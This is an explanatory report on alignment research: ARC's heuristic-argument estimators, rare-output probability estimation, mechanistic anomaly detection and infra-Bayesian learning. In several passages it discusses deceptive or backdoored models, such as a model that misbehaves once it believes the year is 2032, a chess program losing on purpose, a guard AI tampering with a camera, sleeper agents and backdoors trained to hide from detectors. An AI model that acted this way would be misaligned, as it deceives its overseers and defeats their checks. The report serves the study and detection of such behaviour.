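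The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so developers could in principle train a network on them directly. This could take into account a rare disaster that ordinary training might never encounter. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the idea by training one network to imitate a random network of a different width, but it worked no better than ordinary training.

The method used fewer operations than sampling but often took longer on real hardware, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise the code. A more basic problem is that the error may grow with the network's depth. The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks. If K is 3, doubling the depth could multiply the squared error by up to eight.

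The most important restriction is that the method assumes random weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would drop them. ARC's researchers compare their plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step is to update the explanation after each change that training makes to the weights, so that it identifies which extra cumulants to track. They don't yet have a method for this step and expect it to be much harder than the base case. In 2025 they reported substantial progress on a simpler case, in which training changes only the last layer of a network with one very wide hidden layer.

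### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) results on trained networks are limited to tiny examples. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For ARC, explaining such a network means producing a good mechanistic estimate of how often it gets the task right.

The second-largest task is easiest to follow in a network with ten weights, which takes two numbers as input and must therefore pick the smaller. ARC's researchers checked the signs of the weights and compared slopes in a handful of regions. They showed that the network can be wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal, which happens about once in 13,000 tries. This took a few calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

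ARC's researchers also judge an explanation by the coincidences it relies on or leaves unexplained, which they measure in bits. One bit is as surprising as correctly calling a coin toss. The total for the explanation of the ten-weight network is about 40 bits, mostly because two slopes agree to within one part in 2,048. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of selection that went into training it, and this explanation plausibly meets that standard.

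The largest network that ARC's researchers think they more or less understand has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The next one they studied closely has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its 16 hidden neurons do. One, for instance, roughly tracks the largest of the numbers read before the latest one. They used these findings to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other neurons in the 432-weight network have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't keep track of the errors in their approximations. They still had no estimate of that network's accuracy that could compete with sampling, and said that producing one would be a major breakthrough.

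In August 2026 a commenter on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) reported a tool that calculates the 432-weight network's accuracy exactly from the weights. The code is private, and the tool's figure was identical to a sampled estimate. An independent calculation would normally differ slightly from a sampled one, so the tool may have been analysing the same samples. In the same discussion Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, and that no other approach to interpreting networks could handle them either.

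### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and the platform AIcrowd ran a contest on the easier problem of random networks. Entrants wrote programs that received a network's weights and estimated the average output of each neuron in the final layer. AIcrowd scored the programs on squared error and on the number of operations they used. Entrants could use any method, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted "strongly" that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling.

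The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers. The leading entries seemed to combine ARC's third-order method with small trained networks that corrected its estimates. The organisers then increased the depth to 32 layers for Phase 1 and kept the width at 256. The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

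These entries did much better than random sampling. They ran the network on pairs of opposite inputs, spread the inputs evenly over all directions, and skipped neurons that were almost never active. The participant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published methods, with help from a language model, in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. In one team's test, random inputs gave 2.36 times the error of a carefully spaced set. Another entrant proved that, for an idealised, infinitely wide network, no fixed set of up to 66,048 inputs with non-negative weights could improve on the best-known set by more than about 0.02%.

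Mechanistic methods also improved. A team called Puffi modified ARC's third-order method and cut its error at 32 layers by 77%, but the error was still 7.94 times that of running the same networks on carefully spaced inputs. Other entrants combined the two approaches by running the network on chosen inputs and using the mechanistic estimate to make small corrections.

One entrant tested how well low-order cumulants could do at best by supplying the true averages and covariances at every layer, which no real method could know. Even this would have scored about three times worse than the top entry in Phase 1's public ranking, as it stood after AIcrowd rechecked the scores and removed two implausibly good results. The top entry's method is unpublished. jamesrahenry thinks its compute use resembles that of methods that use carefully spaced inputs, but this is only weak evidence of how it works.

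Phase 1 therefore counts against ARC's prediction, at least for networks of that depth and width. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which compares mechanistic estimates only with ordinary random sampling. jamesrahenry ran that comparison across a range of sizes. At width 64, sampling overtook a simple mechanistic method before 24 layers, but at width 1,024 it didn't overtake it until at least 48 layers. At Phase 1's size, the two performed about equally well. These results fit ARC's theory that its methods do better as networks get wider and worse as they get deeper. The scoring may also have hidden some of the advantage of methods that use very little compute, because it capped the bonus for using few operations.

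For Phase 2, the organisers quadrupled the width to 1,024 and halved the depth to 16, which they said was to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Entries closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the winners were due on 15 November. Without the final ranking, the evidence on which kind of method does best comes from Phase 1. A win for a mechanistic entry in Phase 2 would show that these methods can beat improved sampling in wide, moderately deep networks, but not that they have overcome the problem with depth.

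ARC might also learn little from the overall winner. Its researchers offered a separate prize for ideas, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. When a computation does something surprising, such as when simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table or a search program succeeds far more often than expected, people have nearly always worked out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a form of this belief the no-coincidence principle. Christiano thinks the principle very probably holds for neural networks too, since they differ from other computations only in being far more complicated.

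The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians discovered and explained many surprising patterns by hand. Developers now find much more complicated behaviour by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training, and Christiano hopes that a similar search can find the explanations. He considers this bet much riskier than the first and puts the odds at "less than 50-50".

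The evidence so far mainly concerns the first bet. The ten-weight network shows that a trained network can have a complete explanation, but people found that explanation by hand. The method for wide random networks needs no explanation beyond the weights. Neither result shows that an algorithm can discover explanations during training, which the second bet requires.

David Matolcsi, who worked on the theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of the full plan. He finds the first bet dubious, though plausible. He worries most about what he calls empirical regularities. For example, a language model that reads "Barack" is likely to continue with "Obama". The reason lies in American history and nothing inside the model can explain it, so an explanation of the model's behaviour has to treat the pattern as a brute fact about the data. But such an explanation might also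 treat "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, and that claim could conceal deception.

In August 2026 Christiano answered that ARC had changed its position. Its researchers were once willing to treat some facts about a computation as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. They now want to explain everything that follows from the computation itself, and to take as given only facts about where the data comes from. They also prefer the simplest facts that are enough for the explanation. For example, "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of the model. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts shouldn't select it.

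This is a better answer than ARC had when Matolcsi left, but nobody has tested it on a model trained on real data. Another ARC researcher had earlier conceded to Matolcsi that any realistic use of the theory for alignment would have to deal with empirical regularities.

Matolcsi also objected that a search that rewards deeper explanations might waste effort on ones the model hasn't learned. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. The search could use up its time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive. ARC would need a way to direct the search to what the model has learned, and Matolcsi saw no good proposal for one.

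Christiano replied that the newer form of the theory mostly avoids this choice. ARC now looks for one explanation that helps with typical questions about a model, rather than a separate explanation of each behaviour. For a model with a trillion weights, that explanation would be roughly as large as the model. The estimator handles unstructured details by using more computation, much as it tries all 1,024 combinations in the circuit example. The theory still leaves some choice about which facts about the outside world to include. Christiano proposes learning at least as much about the world as the model needs for its predictions.

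Another objection concerns the AI that guards the diamond. People often explain an event by saying that someone competent wanted it to happen. For example, a shop has food because its employees are paid to stock the shelves. If it were enough to say that a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond, that explanation would fit an honest guard and a dishonest one equally well. The same problem arises if the guard builds a second AI to do the work. Christiano agreed about the second AI. He said that ARC's plan offers a way to align the AI that developers train, but can't guarantee that every AI built by that AI will also be aligned.

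Christiano expects bad intentions to show up in an explanation of an AI only as changes in estimated probabilities. If a chess program sometimes loses on purpose, its estimated chance of winning would fall in those games, because a correct explanation has to include whatever makes the program win when it does try. Nothing in ARC's system would directly show that the program wasn't trying. Similarly, developers could estimate the chance that an investigation of the AI's actions would find something terribly wrong. This would miss an AI that could fool the investigation, and Christiano says ARC has more work to do on that case.

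He thinks that if the plan fails, it will probably fail on networks that work in a closed setting, such as a Python interpreter, before any of these questions about the outside world arise. Unknown data could not explain a failure there. The AlgZoo networks are already a test of this kind, since their inputs come from a known distribution and their tasks have exact answers.

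## Have heuristic arguments been used outside ARC?

ARC has proposed two ways to apply heuristic arguments to real models. Low probability estimation would let developers estimate how often a model will do something too rare to show up in tests. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag a normal-looking output that the model produced for an unusual reason. Researchers elsewhere have worked on both problems, but mostly with other methods.

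### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Formally, the task is to estimate Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is an input drawn from a distribution D, M is the model, and C is a yes-or-no test of its output, such as the catastrophe detector in ARC's plan.

Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this at ARC in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using small language models with one, two and four layers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. For each kind, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536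 runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which means favouring inputs that are likely to cause the event, then correcting for that bias. Suppose an input that produces the rare token has a probability of one in 100 million, but the method picks it once in every 1,000 runs. That is 100,000 times too often, so each appearance counts as 1/100,000 of an event. The input appears about 66 times in 65,536 runs, which gives the right estimate of one in 100 million.

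Quadratic logit decomposition, the method closest to heuristic arguments, records the model's internal activations just before the output for each sampled input and splits them into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. Presuming that the parts are independent, it then combines each first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, which may include events absent from the real samples.

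Importance sampling performed best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A method that fits a bell curve did worse, and was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The experiment was also very different from the failures that worry ARC. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could simply filter out a single dangerous token, whereas a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of outputs or actions.

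ARC's researchers still prefer methods that look inside the model, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the event. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but a clever model might notice a mistake, such as an unlikely president. A good estimator would need only a distribution of articles with the uncertain details filled in at random, so nobody would have to write one that fooled the model. The estimator might find three neurons that each check a different detail, detect that the model misbehaves when all three fire, and estimate how often that happens.

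Quadratic logit decomposition can't do this, since it uses only the last layer. Hilton said the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the model's intermediate layers.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), at Johns Hopkins University, took up ARC's task in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They criticised the original scoring for adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't know in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens, so its win under the original scoring is a less useful guide to practice than it first appears.

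They also found that quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate rare events, because two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. Their own method drops the presumption of independence and reaches the rare event in stages, much as one could estimate a one-in-a-million chance by multiplying six one-in-ten chances. It was more accurate than the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally.

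ARC's method could still get the best score when underestimates were penalized heavily. Under ARC's original score, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. A company looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate. But this advantage comes from a bias in the method rather than a better explanation of the model.

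### Anthropic's forecasts

The closest work from a frontier lab is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers. Jones, Tong and colleagues wanted to use a small test to predict failures among the much larger number of requests a model receives after release.

Jones and colleagues measure the probability that the model responds harmfully to each request, then look at how the risk of the worst request grows with the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests gets a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3. The method predicts that it will shrink by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, so the worst of 100,000 should get a harmful response about once in 49 attempts. In practice, they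 fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

When the method used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. The misuse requests included some for instructions on making dangerous chemicals. The method also worked on questions that tested whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

Jones and colleagues call Wu and Hilton's paper the work most related to theirs, but they don't use its methods. Instead, they extrapolate from output probabilities without examining the model's internal structure. A mechanistic estimator must not extrapolate this way. If a model would misbehave only from 2032, requests from 2025 might not reveal it, and the forecast would miss the danger. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only an increase in the number of requests, not a change in the kind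 of requests.

The paper is weak evidence of problem uptake, because Anthropic had its own reason to study rare failures. A model that answers billions of requests will eventually do things that didn't appear in a test of a few thousand. Jones and colleagues also cite earlier research on rare failures in image classifiers and self-driving cars.

### Catching outputs produced for the wrong reason

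ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge without relying on a reporter. In the vault example, the AI normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief has tampered with the camera, the AI makes the same prediction for a different reason. Developers would first explain the AI's predictions in cases they trust, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction. If it didn't, they would investigate, without needing to know in advance what kind of tampering to look for.

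In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple versions of the idea for EleutherAI. They used "quirky" models like those of Mallen and colleagues, which are accurate for Alice and systematically wrong for Bob. The detectors learned from Alice's easy questions and then had to identify Bob's questions in a mix of hard ones from both. The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked one of Bob's examples as more suspicious than one of Alice's, so guessing would score 50%.

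EleutherAI had earlier reported an average score of 95% on an easier version, in which a detector could succeed just by noticing the word "Alice" or "Bob". The new version used 16 names like Alice's and 16 like Bob's, and the test included names that the detectors hadn't seen. These were the best average scores:

| Model | Detector sees only trusted examples | Detector also sees unlabelled test examples |
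|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 79% |

Results varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect with both models. On questions about city populations, however, the detectors averaged 91% with Mistral and 49% with Llama, although Llama had learned to treat the two sets of names differently. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They thought the methods might help in low-stakes settings but needed considerable improvement before anyone relied on them in high-stakes ones.

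Most of the detectors measured how far a model's activations were from those on trusted examples. The team also tried to measure how much different parts of the network affected the answer, which is closer to the idea of finding the answer's cause. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that looked only at activations. After the poor results with Llama, EleutherAI gave the work lower priority.

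More recent results are better. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a new output depends on the same features of the network as trusted outputs do. The researchers make many small random changes to the weights and record how the model's loss on each example rises and falls. Losses should tend to move together on examples that the model handles in the same way, so if a hidden trigger caused the new output, its loss should move more independently of the losses on trusted outputs. The trigger has to rely on weights that can change without disturbing normal behaviour, since ordinary tests would otherwise probably reveal it.

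Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger. On a standard image-model benchmark, their method scored 0.93 out of 1 for defending against seven kinds of attack, while the next best method scored 0.83. On language models, it ranked triggered examples above normal ones at least 98% of the time, even when the attacker had trained the model to make its activations look normal.

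This is good evidence that anomaly detection can work on planted behaviour. It isn't evidence for heuristic arguments, because the method finds correlations by running the model rather than deriving them from the model's structure. It also doesn't show that the method would catch deception that arose during ordinary training, since researchers have no reliable source of such models to test. Keenan and colleagues credit Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu with defining the problem, so ARC's question has influenced academic research. There is no comparable sign that frontier labs have taken up mechanistic anomaly detection.

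ARC itself has put the idea aside for now. Winer, an ARC researcher, writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues are more optimistic, but they are focusing on explaining why models do well in training at all.

### What a lab would still need

No frontier lab is known to use a heuristic-argument method on its models. Quadratic logit decomposition runs on trained language models, but a lab would have little reason to choose it because importance sampling did better in ARC's experiments. ARC's more impressive results, on wide random networks, don't carry over to trained ones. ARC calls handling trained networks "clearly essential" for its methods to be of practical use.

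Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of the structure that training adds, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC also needs to handle real inputs, because its estimators start from a distribution with a known formula and nobody has a formula for what people type into ChatGPT. Winer suggests learning about those inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. He argues that this is safe because, although training may have shaped the model to fool people, nothing has shaped the outside world to do so.

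Even a perfect estimator would need an exact definition of the event to estimate. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model's answer as the definition. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains any bugs. This is precise enough to analyse, but the estimate would then be only as good as GPT-4's judgement. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

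The method would also depend on labs building it into their training, because an outside auditor who received only the finished model couldn't use it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If training could produce weights like that, studying a finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training.

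### The difference from interpretability research at labs

Labs already study the insides of their models through interpretability research, which shares ARC's aim of catching dangerous behaviour that tests miss. Anthropic, for example, has trained probes to detect "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. Such a probe gives a partial account of the model. It may show that a pattern of activations accompanies bad behaviour, and people can understand and use that finding without knowing how the rest of the network works.

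ARC wants a complete account that an algorithm can use. In the 2032 example, an interpretability researcher would want to know what each of the three neurons detects. ARC's estimator wouldn't use that information, but would need the probability that all three fire together. Only a complete account could support a claim that a failure is extremely unlikely, because a partial account may leave out the part that causes the failure.

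Partial accounts are useful much sooner, though, which probably matters more to a company about to release a model. But they can fail outside the setting where researchers developed them. Johnston and colleagues tried a detector inspired by Anthropic's probes but trained on common misconceptions, and it scored only 64% on Mistral.

The most ambitious interpretability research, which seeks explanations reliable enough to train a model against, is closer to ARC's approach than other interpretability work is. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls it quite similar to ARC's agenda, though he thinks ARC's approach is much more likely to succeed. Low probability estimation could test both, since an explanation that captures how a model works should help predict how often the model fails. But a lab that did well on such a test with its own explanations would have adopted the problem ARC works on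 without using ARC's method.

### Christiano's influence at OpenAI and in government

ARC's clearest influence on a frontier lab is through Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, a month after announcing his return to ARC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

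The committee matters more because, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), it has final authority over the release of new models. Christiano can press for better evidence that a model is safe and argue against releasing it if the evidence is poor. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and said in August that he worked there one day a week.

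None of this commits OpenAI to ARC's methods. Christiano explains in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he joined to support safety oversight, and he doesn't mention heuristic arguments. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He asks companies for stronger safeguards, slower development where necessary, openness about risks and shared safety standards, all of which a company could adopt without using ARC's theory.

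Christiano also gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He could hardly ask OpenAI to rely on heuristic arguments now. But if ARC found a method that worked on large trained networks, he would be well placed to persuade the company to try it.

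## What does infra-Bayesianism change in the theory of learning?

ARC hopes to account for everything a network computes, whereas infra-Bayesianism is a theory for a learner that can't fully model its environment. Such a learner may still have reliable partial knowledge, such as knowing how fast a car can brake without knowing whether the driver will. Kosoy and Appel worked out how the learner can use this knowledge to guarantee a certain level of reward.

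### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and updates their probabilities as observations arrive. The AI in an assistance game does the same with a person's possible goals. If the true environment is on the list with any probability above zero, the learner's predictions about what will happen under its own policy eventually match the truth, but they may never do so if the true environment is missing from the list.

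*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates this with coin flips. The learner assumes that the flips are independent and the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). This works well for a biased coin. If the flips strictly alternate, the learner settles on 50%, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable approximation.

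Now suppose the results come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 flips the learner has seen 21 heads, so it gives heads a probability of 67%, but the next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of that run it gives tails 66%, but the next 64 flips are all heads, and the same error recurs with every later run.

A designer could add this pattern to the list, but no list can cover everything. An agent can't compute the predictions of a hypothesis that needs more computation than the agent has, and the real world contains the agent itself and other agents. If Omega can predict Bob perfectly, for example, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would have to contain a perfect model of Bob.

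*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a similar problem in games between learners. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. The strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, so if Alice adopts that strategy, Bob's assumption is false. Nobody has yet found a general and natural class that avoids this problem.

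A commenter on Gelb's post objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are connected to each other, or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner submits a network of n points that are all connected to each other, the first function returns n and the second returns 1, so one question is enough to identify the hidden function.

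The reply on the same page was that such cases are contrived, because designers would need a list of hypotheses that they could write down, that a machine could learn from, and that happened to include an exact description of the universe. This argument is persuasive for an AI that acts in the open world, but less so for one that only plays chess.

### From one distribution to a set of them

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave things unspecified. For example, it might specify only that every second bit in a sequence is 0. Mathematically, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit this description. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which distribution in the set is correct, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to them.

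To evaluate a policy, the agent calculates its expected reward under each distribution in the set and takes the lowest. For a set Ψ and a reward f, this lower expectation is

E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], over all distributions μ in Ψ.

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. Theorists sometimes picture an adversary, Murphy, who sees the policy and picks the worst distribution in the set.

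Many people already make some choices this way. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) retells an experiment in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black equally, but they value both bets less when the ball comes from the unknown urn. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains this, because the values of the two bets on each urn would have to add up to $100. But if someone thinks only that the share of red balls in the unknown urn lies between 40% and 60%, the worst-case expected value of each bet on it is $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

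Gelb uses another bet to show how relying on a single probability distribution can lose a player money. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A correct reply wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the player may decline. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has a 50% chance of being right on either question, so he plays. But Omega can predict the answers and Bob's replies, and it asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would get both questions right, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. To avoid this, he would have to believe that his reply somehow affects the true answer.

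Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set of probability distributions that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever she plans to reply, some distribution in the set gives her an expected loss. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution, so it has the best worst case and she declines.

### An update that keeps to the plan

A good plan should still look best to the agent after it has seen some of the evidence that the plan allowed for. Theorists call this dynamic consistency. Bayesian updating has this property, but updating each distribution in a set separately does not. Diffractor and Vanessa (Appel and Kosoy's names on the forum) demonstrated the problem with a small game. A fair coin lands, the agent sees it, and the agent says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, which pay as follows:

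| Environment | Coin heads, says "heads" | Coin heads, says "tails" | Coin tails, says "heads" | Coin tails, says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" is never worse, so the agent only has to decide what to say on heads. If it always says "tails", it earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it matches the coin, it earns 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.5 and 0.25, so the best plan is always to say "tails". (The example leaves out plans that randomise.)

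Suppose the coin then shows heads. Both environments gave this result the same probability, so an agent that updates each of them separately still considers both possible. Saying "heads" now earns 1 or 0 depending on the environment, and so does saying "tails". Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan. This calculation ignores what the agent would have earned on tails, which was more in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS.

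Appel and Kosoy's solution was to keep a record of that value. They replaced each distribution with an affine measure, which consists of a distribution μ multiplied by a scale λ, plus an offset b. It values a reward f at λE_μ[f] + b. Let L equal 1 on the branches that fit the observation and 0 on the others. The update is then

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)f]).

The first part keeps only the branches that are still possible, without scaling their weights back up. The second part adds to the offset the reward the agent expected from the branches the observation ruled out.

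In the coin game, both environments start with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. After heads, each keeps a weight of 0.5 for the heads branch. The agent would have said "tails" on tails, so COPY's offset becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and that of REVERSE HEADS becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The choices now have these values:

- Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25.
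- Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5.

These are the same numbers as before the flip, so the agent keeps to its plan. The last step rescales the set so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 have lower expectations of 0 and 1, respectively. Here that means subtracting 0.25 from every value and dividing the result by 0.5, which doesn't change which choice is better.

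If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every choice, and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. With several distributions, the offsets help determine which environment is the worst case, so the right choice on heads can depend on what the agent would have done on tails. If it had planned to say "heads" on tails, the offsets would be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" would then have a worst case of 0.25, and saying "tails" would have a worst case of 0.

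### A working agent

For almost six years, infra-Bayesianism existed mainly as mathematics. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presented the first proof-of-concept agent that learns and plans with it. The agent stores only the corner points of each set of affine measures, which is enough because the worst case always occurs at a corner and the update creates no new corners. Given a single affine measure, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

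Most of their tests were bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options (the "arms") with unknown rewards. In one test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, perhaps because an adversary sets them. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always takes the second arm, which pays at least 0.4 per round on average.

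Regret is how much less an agent earns than the best policy would have. An agent that always takes the second arm has a regret of at most 0.3 per round, which occurs when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always takes the first can have a regret of 0.5, when they are 0.3 and 0.8. This doesn't show that Bayesian agents do worse, because Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme case. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also take the second arm.

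The second example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right with probability α. If the agent takes only the opaque box, it earns $10α on average. If it takes both, it gets $11 when the predictor is wrong and $1 when the predictor is right, for an average of 11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α dollars. The two averages are equal at α = 0.55. With a 90% accurate predictor, taking only the opaque box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2.

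The agent of Aryal and colleagues switched from two boxes to one when the predictor's accuracy reached 0.55, as it should. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice can still affect, so it recommends both boxes however good the predictor is, because the money is already in place. The infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies, and its model lets the contents of the box depend on the policy. However, the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and the test involved no Knightian uncertainty.

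The original theory brings such problems into the worst-case framework with what Appel and Kosoy call the Nirvana trick. The set contains one environment for each policy that the predictor might expect. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives an enormous reward. Murphy, who chooses the worst environment for the agent, must therefore choose one in which the prediction is correct. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the current introduction to the theory, covers several other puzzles in which the environment depends on the agent's policy.

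### The trap experiment

Aryal and colleagues also tested whether their agent could learn which of two arms pays better. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm gave more reward, but had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents assigned probabilities to both. Some were greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting as if it were true.

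| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Agent's prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
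| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior, without needing that prior. Bayesian agents that put the risk at 1% when it was 99% kept pulling the trapped arm.

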